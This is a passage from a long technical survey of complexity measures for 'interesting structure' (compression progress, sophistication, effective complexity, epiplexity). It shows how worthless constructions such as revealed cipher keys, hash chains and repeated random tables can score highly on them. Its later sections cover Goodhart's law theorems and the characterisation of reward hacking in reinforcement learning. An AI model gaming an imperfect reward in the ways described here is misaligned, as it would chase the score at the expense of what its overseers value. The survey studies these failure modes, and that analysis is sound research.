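In 2010, the Google researcher Moshe Looks published a similar example in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, crediting it to Steve Rayhawk. A pseudorandom generator expands an n-bit seed into 2^n bits. The observer stores all 2^n bits, then learns the seed and needs only about n bits. The number of bits saved grows without limit as n grows, but as Looks remarks, most people would find it very uninteresting. The two examples are closely related because many ciphers combine the message with a pseudorandom stream, and if the message is all zeros, the encrypted message is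 that stream.

Hardly anything could score higher than the encrypted stream. A sensible compressor never uses much more than one bit to encode each bit it receives, and it can save that bit only once unless its compression first gets worse, which lowers its reward. Total compression progress therefore cannot much exceed the length of the data, and the encrypted stream nearly reaches this limit. Books and films fall well short because an experienced observer can predict part of them from the start, and some of their detail is noise that nobody will ever predict.

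### What the observer could have worked out alone

Looks points out that the saving depends on what the observer could have done without the key. Suppose running time doesn't count and the observer may use any program whose loops have limits fixed in advance. The observer can then store a little over n bits from the start of the stream and a program that tries every possible seed until one reproduces those bits. The matching seed generates the rest. The program and stored bits together are about as long as a program that contains the seed, so the observer gains nothing by learning the seed.

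The exploit disappears here only because the observer already compresses so well. An observer with no limit on running time would gain little from a physics lecture either, since it could already encode its history about as well as any program can. Looks acknowledges that Schmidhuber's principle is for agents with limited resources, which cannot try every seed.

With the logarithmic charge for time, Looks puts the cost at about n + log n before the observer learns the seed and about n afterwards, a gain of only log n. These figures leave out two items that matter for streams of other lengths. The search program also has to contain the n stored bits, and the program with the seed still needs time to write out the stream. Let L be the length of the stream, and suppose that testing one seed takes about n steps. Leaving out the generator's code, which both programs contain, the costs are

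- before: n + log₂(n × 2^n) = 2n + log₂ n
- after: n + log₂ L
- gain: n + log₂ n − log₂ L.

In Rayhawk's case, L is 2^n, so the two items cancel and the gain is log₂ n, as Looks found. The same seed gives a larger gain when the stream is shorter. For a 128-bit seed and a stream of 10^12 bits, the three kinds of observer compare as follows.

| Observer | Cost before | Cost after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
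| Running time is free | about 128 | 128 | about 0 |
| Logarithmic charge for time | 263 | 168 | 95 |
| Cannot search the seeds | 10^12 | 128 | nearly 10^12 |

The gain is only 95 bits because the seed is short. If the device uses a seed of 5 × 10^11 bits for the same stream, the search program's total is about 10^12 bits, the same as storing the stream. Once the seed appears, the total falls to about 5 × 10^11 bits, so the observer saves half the stream. This assumes that no attack on the generator is much faster than trying every seed. Under the logarithmic charge, the device therefore needs a long seed to produce a large gain.

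The charge also applies only to running a program, not to finding it. A program with the right seed written into it exists from the beginning and comes to 168 bits. An observer that always had the program with the lowest total would already have this one and would gain nothing. An observer gains the 95 bits if it can write the search program but has not run it. Running it would take about ten trillion years at 10^18 seeds per second, so an observer that encoded its history this way could never read the short file back. A practical compressor stores the stream in full, which puts it in the last row of the table.

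### Repeating the trick

A device can repeat the exploit with a new key each time. When a new encrypted stream arrives, the history takes more bits to encode, but the reward does not fall, because the old and new compressors are both tested on the longer history. When the key arrives, the history takes fewer bits to encode and the observer gets the reward.

Repetition also works under the logarithmic charge. After k streams, a program that contains all the seeds needs about kL steps, so the k-th seed is worth n + log₂ n − log₂(kL) bits. In the example, the millionth seed is still worth 75 bits, and the first million together are worth about 77 million. The device has to reveal the seeds one at a time, because searching for a million unknown seeds takes only a million times as long as searching for one. That adds 20 bits to the charge, so revealing them all together would be worth little more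 than revealing one.

Penalizing the observer for new noise would not fix the formula, because the observer could then do best by sitting in the dark. The reward at each step would be the fall in the compressed length of the observer's whole history. Over a lifetime, these rewards add up to the compressed length at the start minus the compressed length at the end, so the observer does best if its whole history compresses to almost nothing.

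Schmidhuber could reply that the observer will get bored with the device. This reply works if the compressor can encode the history in any order and has learned from earlier rounds that a displayed key unlocks the preceding stream. It can then use the next key without improving further, so the old and new compressors do equally well and the reward is zero. The reply fails for a predictor that reads the history from front to back, because it cannot use a key that comes after the stream. It has to store each new key in its own parameters, which counts as an improvement every time.

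Even with the more flexible compressor, the device can change how it presents the key. It might write the key backwards in one round and hide it in every seventh letter of a page of text in the next. Each time, the observer learns a few bits about the new hiding place and saves a trillion bits.

Another possible repair starts from Schmidhuber's assumption that a better explanation of the past can only help to predict the future. A key that the device uses once and then discards doesn't help predict later data, so one might reward only improvements that carry over to new data. The device can get around this by revealing the key halfway through the stream, which makes the second half perfectly predictable.

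### Weighting the data by importance

Looks proposes weighted compression progress, in which someone assigns a weight to each kind of data before the observer starts learning. Progress on pseudorandom streams gets zero weight, while progress on the knowledge in books or on images of human faces gets a positive weight. Looks calls this version less elegant but perhaps more practical, and thinks it describes people better. People care about faces and relationships from the start, and Looks argues that even music and mathematics are worth compressing only because they grow out of bodily experience.

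Schmidhuber's formula was attractive because it seemed to derive what is interesting from learning alone. Adding weights removes much of that appeal, because someone has to decide in advance which data matter, and the formula then measures only how fast the observer learns about them.

The weights may not stop the exploit either. A device can encrypt a library or a large collection of portraits and then reveal the key. If the weight depends on the decrypted content, the observer earns the full reward for every page, including pages it has read many times. If the weight depends on how the data look before decryption, the encrypted library counts as noise and earns nothing, but so does any real phenomenon that looks random until someone understands it.

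Looks adds that people do not simply maximize total progress. Standard theory multiplies the value of a reward by a constant factor for each unit of delay. Experiments suggest that people and many animals instead value a reward r after a delay t at roughly r/(1 + t), which makes their preferences change as rewards come closer. For example, a reward of 10 in nine days is worth 1 today, and a reward of 15 in ten days is worth about 1.4, so they prefer the larger one. Nine days later the rewards are worth 10 and 7.5, so they prefer the smaller one. Looks suggests that people with such preferences tend to spoil their own pleasures by taking them too quickly, and that they most enjoy art that prevents this by limiting the pace. Revealing everything at once would not suit them, but the device could easily release its keys at whatever pace they liked best.

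### Interestingness as a forecast

An observer can measure its compression progress only after learning, but a system that generates its own training tasks has to choose among them beforehand. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) therefore redefines interestingness as expected future compression progress and examines how well past progress predicts it.

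Let x be the observer's compressed experience followed by a new object, and let K^r(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x within r steps. As r grows, this length stays level for long stretches and drops whenever more computation uncovers a pattern. The observer has seen part of this curve and wants to know whether it will drop again.

The answer comes from counting strings. A shortest description of k bits consists of m bits that state the regularities, which is the sophistication of x, and k − m bits of random detail. About 2^(k−m) strings share the same curve and differ only in this detail. Suppose the last drop came from a pattern of m bits, and the observer has since searched through patterns of up to t bits without success. About 2^(k−m) strings fit these observations and never drop again, while only about 2^(k−t) drop later. If all strings of the same length are equally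 likely, the chance of another drop is roughly

2^(−(t − m)),

up to a factor that grows polynomially with the length of x. Every additional bit of fruitless search halves the chance.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber find the same exponential decline if strings with short programs are more likely. But when the current description is 100 bits longer than t, another drop is about 99 times as likely as in the first case, and the expected saving is about 2,475 times as large. If strings that are slow to compute are also less likely, the expected progress is close to zero. In the first two cases, the size and number of earlier drops make almost no difference compared with how recent the last one was. Many practical systems instead rely mainly on the size of the latest progress.

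These results use a time scale that no physical computer can reach. Searching patterns of t bits means allowing as many steps as the longest-running t-bit program that halts. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore also ran every short program in three simple systems that can carry out any computation, at least when their memory is unlimited:

- In 2-tag systems, a rule repeatedly deletes the first two symbols of a word and appends others that depend on the first one. They ran about 120 million sets of rules, each for up to 100,000 steps.
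- In Rule 110, each cell in a row changes according to its own state and the states of its two neighbours. They ran about 34 million starting patterns on a ring of 512 cells.
- Brainfuck is a programming language with eight instructions, of which they used seven. They ran about 2.3 billion programs of up to 11 instructions.

They compared the lengths and running times of programs that produced the same output. In all three systems, the longer it had been since the last drop, the less progress remained on average. The penalty for slow programs mattered less than in the theory, especially for Rule 110.

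### Secrets on a schedule

The theorem and the experiments both concern typical objects, but an optimizer can build untypical ones, even if they are rare. Herrmann and Schmidhuber note that every possible curve belongs to some string, and that strings whose progress resumes after a long pause are merely rare.

For example, a file could contain 41 pseudorandom streams of 10,000 bits each, with seeds of 20, 21, 22 and so on up to 60 bits. An observer can find the first seed with about a million trials, and each later seed takes twice as many as the one before, up to about 10^18. Each time the observer doubles its effort, it finds a new seed and saves nearly 10,000 bits. Its last breakthrough is always recent, so a forecast based on how recent that breakthrough was stays high. A device that displays small secrets at regular intervals has the same effect without requiring the observer to search.

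The file does not contradict the theorem, because all 41 seeds would turn up almost at once on the theorem's time scale. It does affect the practical advice Herrmann and Schmidhuber draw from their results, which is to track how recently substantial progress occurred. An observer who followed this advice would correctly expect more compression, but nobody would want what the observer learns.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber suspect that weather, living things and some fractals keep yielding patterns at many scales, and that a long record of progress is a better sign for such objects than recency alone. But the file of seeds also has a long and steady record. *Position* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026), an earlier version of the argument, warns that synthetic data may bring some early progress and then run out, though a device that keeps choosing new keys does not run out.

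*Position* also answers critics who think a system should judge an object by its content and not by the shape of its curve. Herrmann and Schmidhuber reply that an experienced system can do both, because it learns which families of objects tend to reward further study. This seems to be the closest Schmidhuber has come to addressing the revealed key in print. He probably knew of the objection by 2010, since Looks thanks him for discussing the paper, but neither of the 2026 papers mentions it, and Yudkowsky's account of the Summit does not include an answer. The reply about content would not resolve the objection, because the system learns to predict compression, not worth. A system with long experience of a key-revealing device would rightly expect more compression from it.

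Schmidhuber's 2008 paper contains a better defence. It treats curiosity as an addition to rewards for solving outside problems, and explicitly sets aside the possibility that curiosity could do harm. A robot with a job to do would lose only some time to a key-revealing device, as long as its outside rewards were large enough to compete with a trillion saved bits. The defence does not cover an AI whose only goal is compression progress, which is the case Yudkowsky raised.

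## Mathematical constructions: measures that separate structure from noise

A hash chain can be very deep, and revealing a key can produce huge compression progress, yet the rule behind each fits on a page. A measure that counts only the length of the rule should give both a low score. In 1974 Andrei Kolmogorov proposed splitting data into a model and noise, and several later measures count only the bits in the model.

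### Models and the detail they leave open

Vitányi's *Meaningful Information* illustrates the split with a series of astronomical observations. One part of the description gives the laws of gravity and their parameter values, and the other lists the measurement errors, which the laws don't determine.

A simpler example shows how to choose the model. Suppose x records a million tosses of a coin that lands heads 10 percent of the time. The coin produces about 0.469 bits of information per toss. Three possible descriptions of x compare as follows, with rough figures for the models.

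| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the detail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fair coin | 50 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,050 |
| A coin with 10 percent heads | 100 | 469,000 | 469,100 |
| This exact record | 469,100 | 0 | 469,100 |

The fair coin is a bad model because it makes the total too long. The other two models give equally short totals, but the one that spells out the exact record includes all the noise. The score, about 100 bits here, is therefore the length of the shortest model that reaches the minimum total.

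Sophistication expresses the model as a function f that turns an input d into x:

soph(x) = min { K(f) : f(d) = x and K(f) + |d| = K(x), up to a constant }.

The function must be total, meaning that it halts on every input.

Effective complexity, which the physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd introduced, uses a probability distribution E instead. Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008), in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*, gave it a precise definition. Let H(E) be the entropy of E, the average number of bits needed to specify one outcome. The effective complexity of x is the smallest K(E) that meets two conditions:

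- K(E) + H(E) is at most K(x) + Δ, where Δ is a small tolerance.
- x is a typical outcome of E, so its probability is not much below 2^(−H(E)).

For the biased coin, H(E) is 469,000 bits and the effective complexity is again about 100. A record of fair coin tosses also has a low effective complexity. Ay and colleagues prove that an incompressible string of n bits has an effective complexity of little more than log n.

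### The strings with the highest scores

To score high, a string must have no good short model. A diagonal argument proves that such strings exist. For strings of a million bits, let each model be a finite set of strings, so that the detail gives a string's position in the set. Fewer than 2^499,000 models are shorter than 499,000 bits. Those with at most 2^501,000 members together contain fewer than 2^1,000,000 strings, so at least one million-bit string belongs to none of them. Let x be the first such string.

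The shortest description of x is only about 499,000 bits long. Knowing how many programs shorter than 499,000 bits halt is enough to compute all the sets, and so to find x. But any model of x shorter than 499,000 bits leaves more than 501,000 bits unspecified, so a description that uses it is about 2,000 bits too long. The shortest acceptable model is therefore nearly as long as the whole description.

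Vitányi proves the stronger result that, for every length n, some string has a sophistication of at least n − log n − 2 log log n, up to a constant. For a string of a million bits, this bound is only about 29 bits less than the string's length, ignoring the constant. Ay and colleagues prove nearly the same for effective complexity. Kolmogorov asked whether objects of this kind can occur in nature.

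Nobody can prove that a particular string has very high sophistication. Gregory Chaitin proved that every formal system has a limit L such that it cannot prove that any particular string has Kolmogorov complexity greater than L. Sophistication is never much larger than Kolmogorov complexity, so the same limit applies to it. Finzi and colleagues put L at no more than a few thousand bits for typical universal computers.

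### What the model part contains

Finding x in the diagonal argument required knowing which programs halt. In *On the equivalence between minimal sufficient statistics, minimal typical models*, Bauwens (2009) shows a systematic connection between a string's minimal sufficient statistic, which is its shortest acceptable model, and the halting sequence, which is Bennett's list K of whether each program halts.

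If all programs run side by side, some that will eventually halt are still running when a shortest description of x first appears. Bauwens defines k so that a program chosen by coin tosses has probability 2^(−k), to within a factor of two, of being one of these. The later the description appears, the larger k is. Given k, the minimal sufficient statistic of x is enough to determine which programs shorter than about k bits halt.

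The statistic can also contain other information. Bauwens constructs strings that contain only about k bits of information about halting but whose minimal sufficient statistic is much longer than k. For any chosen power of k, infinitely many strings have a statistic longer than that. In other strings, the statistic's length exceeds k by a fixed fraction of the string's length. A shortest program for a string x determines the statistic and therefore its length. Bauwens chooses x so that its shortest program contains very little information about k, which means the statistic's length cannot be close to k and must be much larger.

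Bauwens doubts that these exceptions matter much in practice. Even with generous assumptions about the constants, exceptions that exceed a power of k occur only in strings longer than 2^65,536 bits. In the other exceptions, most of the statistic is still halting information. A slightly weaker definition, which does not count the information in the model's length, removes the exceptions. The minimal model is then equivalent to an initial segment of the halting sequence.

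This result weakens the hope that the model would describe what x is about. Under the weaker definition, the minimal model depends on x only through one number, which plays the role of k. If a symphony and a genome had the same number, their "meaningful" parts would be the same list of halting programs. Mathematicians would value a long list of this kind, but a sophisticated string contains it in a compact form that, like the digits of Ω, is hopelessly slow to use.

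### Why ordinary objects score near zero

Ay and colleagues prove that an n-bit string with effective complexity above roughly log n bits must have astronomical logical depth. Suppose a string x has a near-minimal program of y bits that finishes within f(y) steps, where f is a simple, fast-growing function such as 2^y. Fewer than 2^(y+1) strings can be printed by programs of at most y bits within f(y) steps, so picking x out of this set takes only about y bits. Describing the set itself takes only y and the rule for f. For a million-bit string, that is about 29 bits for y and perhaps a few dozen for f.

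This set is therefore a very short model that fits x about as well as any other. The theorem covers strings that meet a mild regularity condition, as most do, and requires a tolerance Δ large enough to absorb the few extra bits. The function f can also grow much faster than 2^y with almost no penalty. Ay and colleagues suggest a tower of exponents of height y.

The slow growth law implies that no physical process can be expected to produce a string whose depth exceeds such a tower, so genomes, cities and hash chains all stay below the threshold. An optimizer that maximized effective complexity would not find the top scorers or anything valuable, because everything it could build would score close to zero and it would have almost no reason to prefer a forest to a hash chain.

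### Choices hidden in the definition

The tolerance Δ can be chosen freely, and the choice has large effects. If Δ exceeds about n + log n − K(x), the string x counts as simple whatever it contains.

Gell-Mann and Lloyd also allow constraints on which distributions qualify. Ay and colleagues give the example of a scientist who thinks it is important that the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, is about 1/137. This scientist accepts only theories that predict roughly that value, and so finds a higher effective complexity in the universe than a colleague who considers the value an accident.

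Constraints therefore let someone specify what matters, much like the weights that Looks added to compression progress. The depth theorem also limits how much the constraints can add. If Δ is large enough, and x and the constraints meet some technical conditions, an object of ordinary depth exceeds the threshold by at most about the length of a program that checks the constraints. Almost all of a genome's score would then have to come from a list of properties that somebody wrote down.

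The most delicate choice in defining sophistication is the requirement that the model be a total function. Vitányi shows that without it, every string has a sophistication of about zero. Suppose f(d) = x is a good description of x. A universal interpreter can replace f as the model if the program for f is moved into the input alongside d. The total description length hardly changes, but the same short interpreter now serves as the model for every string. The requirement excludes the interpreter, which isn't total because it never halts when it runs a program that never halts.

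Vitányi acknowledges that this might make the split look less objective, but replies that finite sets, computable probability distributions and total functions all give the same amount of meaningful information, up to a term of about log n. The score collapses all at once when the class of models includes a universal interpreter, rather than shrinking steadily as the class grows.

This defence works for an observer with unlimited time, but Finzi and colleagues show that it fails for the most obvious practical version, which compares descriptions with the shortest program that prints x within a time limit. An interpreter with a built-in timer always halts, so it is total. It also fits every string, so the score again fails to separate structure from noise.

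### Epiplexity and how to estimate it

Epiplexity limits the observer's computing power in a different way. It applies to a random variable X, usually a whole dataset, and not to a single string. A candidate program P has to do two things within T steps: generate samples and calculate the probability P(x) of any given x. The best program P* minimizes

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)],

where E[…] is the average over X. The epiplexity of X is the length of P*. The remaining term is the time-bounded entropy, the number of bits that still look random to the observer. Calculating probabilities is what rules out the interpreter with a timer. It can easily turn an input into x, but to find the probability of x it would have to search through all possible inputs.

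Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a pseudorandom generator has almost no epiplexity for any observer limited to polynomial time. A program P saves at least t bits on an n-bit string if it gives that string a probability of at least 2^(−(n−t)). Probabilities add up to 1, so P can do this for at most one in 2^t of all n-bit strings. If P did this noticeably more often on the generator's output, it could be used to distinguish that output from random strings, and the generator would not be secure. The expected saving is therefore no more than about two bits. A constant-size program that treats all strings as equally likely already does about as well, so the best program can't be much longer.

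Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks. The network predicts each piece of data Z_i before learning from it, and its loss is the number of bits it would need to encode that piece. If P_i is the network at step i and P_M is the final network, the estimate is

|P| ≈ Σ [log 1/P_i(Z_i) − log 1/P_M(Z_i)].

This is the area between the loss curve and the final loss. Pure noise gives a flat curve and no area, while a simple pattern gives a small area because the loss drops almost at once. The area is large only if the network keeps learning for a long time.

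The method is a heuristic. A more rigorous method trains a second network on data that the first network generates and counts the bits needed to specify the second network's training. It takes 2 to 10 times as long, and its estimates are typically several times lower, but the two methods usually rank datasets similarly.

### What the experiments found

Some of the experiments use cellular automata, rows of cells that change according to a fixed rule. Networks received a row of 64 cells and were trained to predict the row 48 steps later. They learned Rule 15 very quickly and made no progress on Rule 30. They kept improving on Rule 54 as training continued. Only Rule 54 had high epiplexity, although all three rules are equally short.

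Hiding part of the data can also raise the score. In another experiment, networks had to predict a 32-cell row after four steps of Rule 30, with up to five of the starting cells hidden. Epiplexity grew with the number of hidden cells. The results are consistent with a network that tries every combination of hidden values (32 for five cells) and eliminates those that do not fit. This method takes a more elaborate program than the one that generated the data.

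Finzi and colleagues also trained networks on online chess games, written either with the moves first and the final position second, or with the position first. Working out the moves from the position is harder, and the data in that order had higher epiplexity. After further training on 50,000 examples, the two kinds of network solved chess puzzles equally well, but those that had seen the position first were clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

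With a budget of 6 × 10^18 arithmetic operations, English web text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images. More than 99 percent of the information in the images was random. This ranking fits the observation that training on text transfers to more kinds of tasks than training on images does.

One result comes close to a test of optimization. Adaptive Data Optimization, a method from 2025, steers training towards the parts of a text collection where the loss is falling fastest, which tends to increase the area under the curve. In models with 1.3 billion parameters, it produced higher epiplexity than ordinary sampling and better overall results on seven tasks. But it could choose only among texts people had already collected, so it could not have found a degenerate solution.

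Finzi and colleagues caution that epiplexity measures the amount of structure regardless of its content. A dataset can contain a great deal of learnable structure that doesn't help with a given task.

### A table of random numbers

Suppose a fixed table assigns a random 64-bit number to each key from one to a million. Each training example is a key and its number, and the keys appear in random order, about a hundred times each. A large enough network can memorize all 64 million bits of the table, even though they contain nothing worth knowing.

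The estimate from training loss gives this table a high score. No learner can predict an entry before seeing it, so the first appearances alone add 64 million bits of loss. Once the network has memorized the table, the entries add almost none. The area under the curve is therefore at least 64 million bits, and more if the network must see each entry several times. The more rigorous estimate can't be much lower, because a code that reproduces the trained network also reproduces the table.

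The keys are random and take about 20 bits each, or two billion bits for all hundred million examples. Structure then makes up about 3 percent of the total information, compared with less than 1 percent for the images. An optimizer could raise its score just by making the table longer.

The formal definition gives a less clear answer. A program can store the table, or it can start with no entries and memorize them as it reads through the dataset. The second option is possible because X is the whole dataset. If a and b are the lengths of the two programs' code without the entries, the numbers of bits required, leaving out the keys, are as follows.

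| Program | Length | Cost of the numbers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores the table | 64 million + a | 0 | 64 million + a |
| Memorizes as it reads | b | 64 million | 64 million + b |

The totals differ only by a − b, which might be a few hundred bits in either direction. The epiplexity is about 64 million bits if a is smaller and a few hundred bits if b is smaller, so it depends on the programming language. The training estimate avoids this ambiguity because it evaluates the data with a network whose weights are fixed, so the network cannot memorize the data during evaluation.

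A tolerance like the Δ in effective complexity would solve this problem. If the definition used the shortest program within, say, 1,000 bits of the best total, that program would be the one that memorizes, and the table would score close to zero. Sophistication already treats the table this way, because the model is an instruction to look up entries in a table and the table itself counts as detail.

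### Keys that no learner can find

The tolerance would not remove a related construction, which Finzi and colleagues use to prove that epiplexity can grow without limit. It uses pseudorandom functions, each of which has a secret key and produces outputs that look random to anyone without that key. For example, a dataset could be built from 500,000 of these functions, each with its own 128-bit key. Each example would contain a function's index number, a fresh random input and the function's 64-bit output, and each function would appear in a hundred examples.

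A program that contains all the keys is about 64 million bits long and predicts every output. Memorizing outputs while reading the data doesn't help a program predict later ones, because the inputs almost never repeat. A program also can't work out the keys, since that would take about 2^128 trials for each function. The dataset should therefore have an epiplexity of about 64 million bits even with the tolerance, though the keys are as pointless as the random table.

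The existing proof guarantees much less than this. Finzi and colleagues assume only that one-way functions exist, and show that for some choice of key, epiplexity grows at least as fast as log n, where n is the length of the data. If every efficient attack on the function has an exponentially small chance of success, the same counting argument gives an epiplexity proportional to the length of the key.

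The training estimate gives this dataset a low score because training would never find the keys, so it avoids the definition's mistake of rewarding keys that nobody could learn. The estimate fails in a different case, where it rewards a table that anybody could memorize.

Finzi and colleagues list configuration files full of randomly generated keys and hashes as data with almost nothing to learn. That is true of values that appear once, but the table's entries recur. Their warning that epiplexity does not account for content applies to the table. That warning is a reasonable defence for a tool that ranks existing datasets, because people can also test how useful the data are. It is weaker for another use they hope for, guiding the generation of synthetic data, because a system that generated data to maximize the estimate could fill them with random tables.

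### The measures compared

Each construction exploits a different measure. The table below shows how the constructions score, assuming the hash functions and ciphers are secure and the hash chain starts from a random value.

| Measure | Widely spaced hash chain | Encrypted stream, key shown later | Random table, repeated | Keyed functions, keys never shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical depth | High | Low | Low | Low |
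| Compression progress | Low | High | Depends on the compressor | Low |
| Sophistication and effective complexity | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Epiplexity, as defined | Low | Low | Unsettled | High |
| Epiplexity, estimated from training | Low | Low | High | Low |

Sophistication and effective complexity exclude all four constructions, but they also give low scores to everything people value. The strings that score high contain information about which programs halt, and no known process could produce them.

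Requiring high scores on several of the other measures at once would not help much, because a single file can contain a hash chain, an encrypted stream followed by its key, a repeated random table and the outputs of keyed functions. The chain makes the whole file deep, and the other parts give it high compression progress and epiplexity.

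## Theorems about maximizing an imperfect measure

The constructions prove that worthless objects can score very high on logical depth, compression progress and epiplexity. An optimizer might still find something valuable if enough valuable objects score just as high. Several general theorems describe how much worth to expect at the highest scores when a criterion is an imperfect measure of worth.

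### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts Goodhart effects by their cause. Regressional effects come from random error in the measure. Suppose one reader rates how interesting a thousand stories are, and an editor picks the story with the highest rating. That story is probably good, but the reader has probably overrated it.

Extremal effects occur when the highest scores lie far outside the range where anyone has checked the measure. For example, logical depth separates fossils from ordinary rocks, but the deepest strings anyone could build are probably hash chains.

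In a causal effect, someone changes the measure without changing what it used to reflect. Visitors spend longer in front of interesting paintings, so viewing time is a fair sign of how interesting a painting is. A museum that locked its visitors in for an hour would raise viewing times without making any painting more interesting.

Adversarial effects involve other people with goals of their own. The standard example is a story, perhaps untrue, about a colonial government in India that paid for dead cobras, so people bred them. A foundation that paid for compression progress would have a similar problem, because people could encrypt worthless files and sell the foundation the keys.

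*Embedded Agency* (2019) treats regressional effects as the easiest to correct, since Bayesian statistics can estimate how much a high score overstates true value. Extremal effects are harder to anticipate because the measure works well until the search reaches unfamiliar cases. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* doubts that regressional effects should count as Goodhart effects, because any imprecise measure causes some loss. But random error alone can ruin a measure if very large errors are common enough.

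### Value plus error

The basic model is

score = value + error.

Suppose that value and error are independent and that each follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An object with a score of 10 has some value v and an error of 10 − v. The likelihood of that combination is proportional to

e^(−v²/2) × e^(−(10−v)²/2) = e^(−25) × e^(−(v−5)²).

This curve is symmetric around v = 5, so the expected value is 5. Half of the score is luck.

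Optimizing the score does raise value, but inefficiently. Only about one object in 1.3 trillion scores 10 or more, while one in 3.5 million has a value of 5 or more. An optimizer that could select for value directly would do about as well with a few million candidates as this one does with more than a trillion. Expected value still rises without limit as the score increases, reaching 50 at a score of 100.

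The result changes completely if large errors are more likely. Suppose value is still normally distributed with mean 0, but the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1.

| Score | Expected value with normal error | Expected value with heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 |

With the second kind of error, an object that scores 100 is hardly better than one chosen at random, and worse on average than one that scores 5.

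The forum post *When is Goodhart catastrophic* explains the difference by how fast the probabilities fall. A normal variable that exceeds 4 standard deviations has less than a 1 percent chance of also exceeding 5. When value and error are both normal, very large amounts of either are so rare that a high score most likely comes from a moderate amount of both. An error that follows the 1/x³ rule and exceeds 10 has a 75 percent chance of also exceeding 11. Extra error is then much more likely than extra value, and error accounts for nearly the whole score.

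*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. If value and error are independent, the error has a slightly stronger form of this property, and its tail is sufficiently heavier than the value's, the expected value of objects with extreme scores falls back to the average of all objects. If instead the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and value has no upper limit, the expected value grows without limit as the score rises.

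"Catastrophic" here means only that optimizing gains nothing. A reader of the forum post objected that ending up where one started is not a disaster. The reply was that an average outcome may itself be bad. For a very capable AI, it might mean a world in a random state.

### Weak and strong forms of the law

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) use the same model but study the correlation between value and score among the highest-scoring objects. They call Goodhart's law weak if this correlation falls to zero, so that further optimization is useless, and strong if it becomes negative, so that further optimization does harm.

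Their simplest case has values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an error with an exponential distribution. If an exponential error exceeds some threshold, the expected excess is the same whatever the threshold. Once the score is high enough, expected value therefore levels off, which is the weak form.

With a power-law error, like the 1/x³ rule, expected value rises at first, then drops sharply and finally returns to its starting point of one half. The correlation turns negative because low-value objects need a larger error to pass a given threshold, and the larger the error needed, the more a power-law error exceeds it on average. Low-value objects therefore get a disproportionate share of the very highest scores.

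A high overall correlation between score and value gives little protection when the errors are heavy-tailed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rule of thumb for this case. With a correlation of 0.9, it is risky to select less than the top half, and with 0.99, it is risky to select less than the top 14 percent. By the same rule, selecting the top 1 percent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

They also simulated 100,000 algorithms that recommend content to a user. The measure underestimated how far earlier recommendations would shift the user's tastes, but its correlation with the true goal was 0.8. The algorithm that scored highest on the measure had a true score of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best algorithm.

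All but one of these theorems assume that error is independent of value. For the exception, El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worst case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of value, but very large errors are more likely for worse objects. Expected value in this case falls without limit as the score rises.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption of independence in two cases. In the first, value and error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, and value has the larger variance. The expected value at a high score is then about (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) times the score. If a = 2 and b = 1, expected value is about two thirds of the score when value and error are independent, and about three quarters when c = −0.5. The correlation between value and score among top scorers still falls to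 zero, but value keeps rising, which the paper calls benign.

In the second case, large errors go mostly to objects of low value, and expected value falls to its minimum. It falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. Doubling the score divides the expected value by four if the error's density falls as 1/x³, and by eight if it falls as 1/x⁴. So when value and error depend on each other, the weight of the tail alone does not determine how optimization affects expected value.

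A small change to the normal model makes the same point. Suppose value is a standard normal variable, and the error is normal with a variance greater than 1 for objects with values between −1 and 1 but exactly zero for all others. The measure is then perfect for every exceptional object, yet selecting for ever higher scores eventually stops raising the expected value. An extreme score almost always comes from an unexceptional object with a huge error, because an object with a value that high is far rarer. Kwa and colleagues, who devised the example, say the expected value approaches 0 as the score increases. It actually approaches 1, because unexceptional objects with values near 1 need slightly smaller errors to reach the same score.

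### Rewards that cannot be gamed

One could ask for a guarantee that does not depend on probabilities. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) look for pairs of reward functions where raising one can never lower the other. They study reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible. They call two reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises one's expected total and lowers the other's.

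The theorem applies to environments with finitely many states and actions, where rewards depend only on the current state and action. If the agent may use any policy, including ones that choose actions at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same total reward.

A criterion can fail this test even if it ranks every object correctly. Suppose a symphony is worth 10, a sketch for it 9 and a blank page 0, and the criterion scores them 10, 1 and 0. Tossing a fair coin to choose between the symphony and the blank page has an expected score of 5 and an expected worth of 5, while making the sketch has a score of 1 and a worth of 9. Choosing the coin toss over the sketch therefore raises the expected score but lowers the expected worth.

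The theorem also holds for policies that score close to the maximum and for policies that are nearly deterministic. It fails for finite sets of policies, where a useful unhackable reward always exists. For instance, if a robot chooses which of three equally important rooms to clean, its reward can safely leave out one room. If the reward leaves out two, the robot will prefer cleaning the one rewarded room to cleaning both of the others.

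Any formula for interesting structure is almost certainly hackable in this sense, but so is any other practical measure, including excellent ones. In the example, an optimizer that maximized the criterion would make the right choice and write the symphony. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and write that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". The theorem rules out a guarantee that a criterion is safe to optimize, but it doesn't show how badly any particular criterion would do.

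### Measures that leave something out

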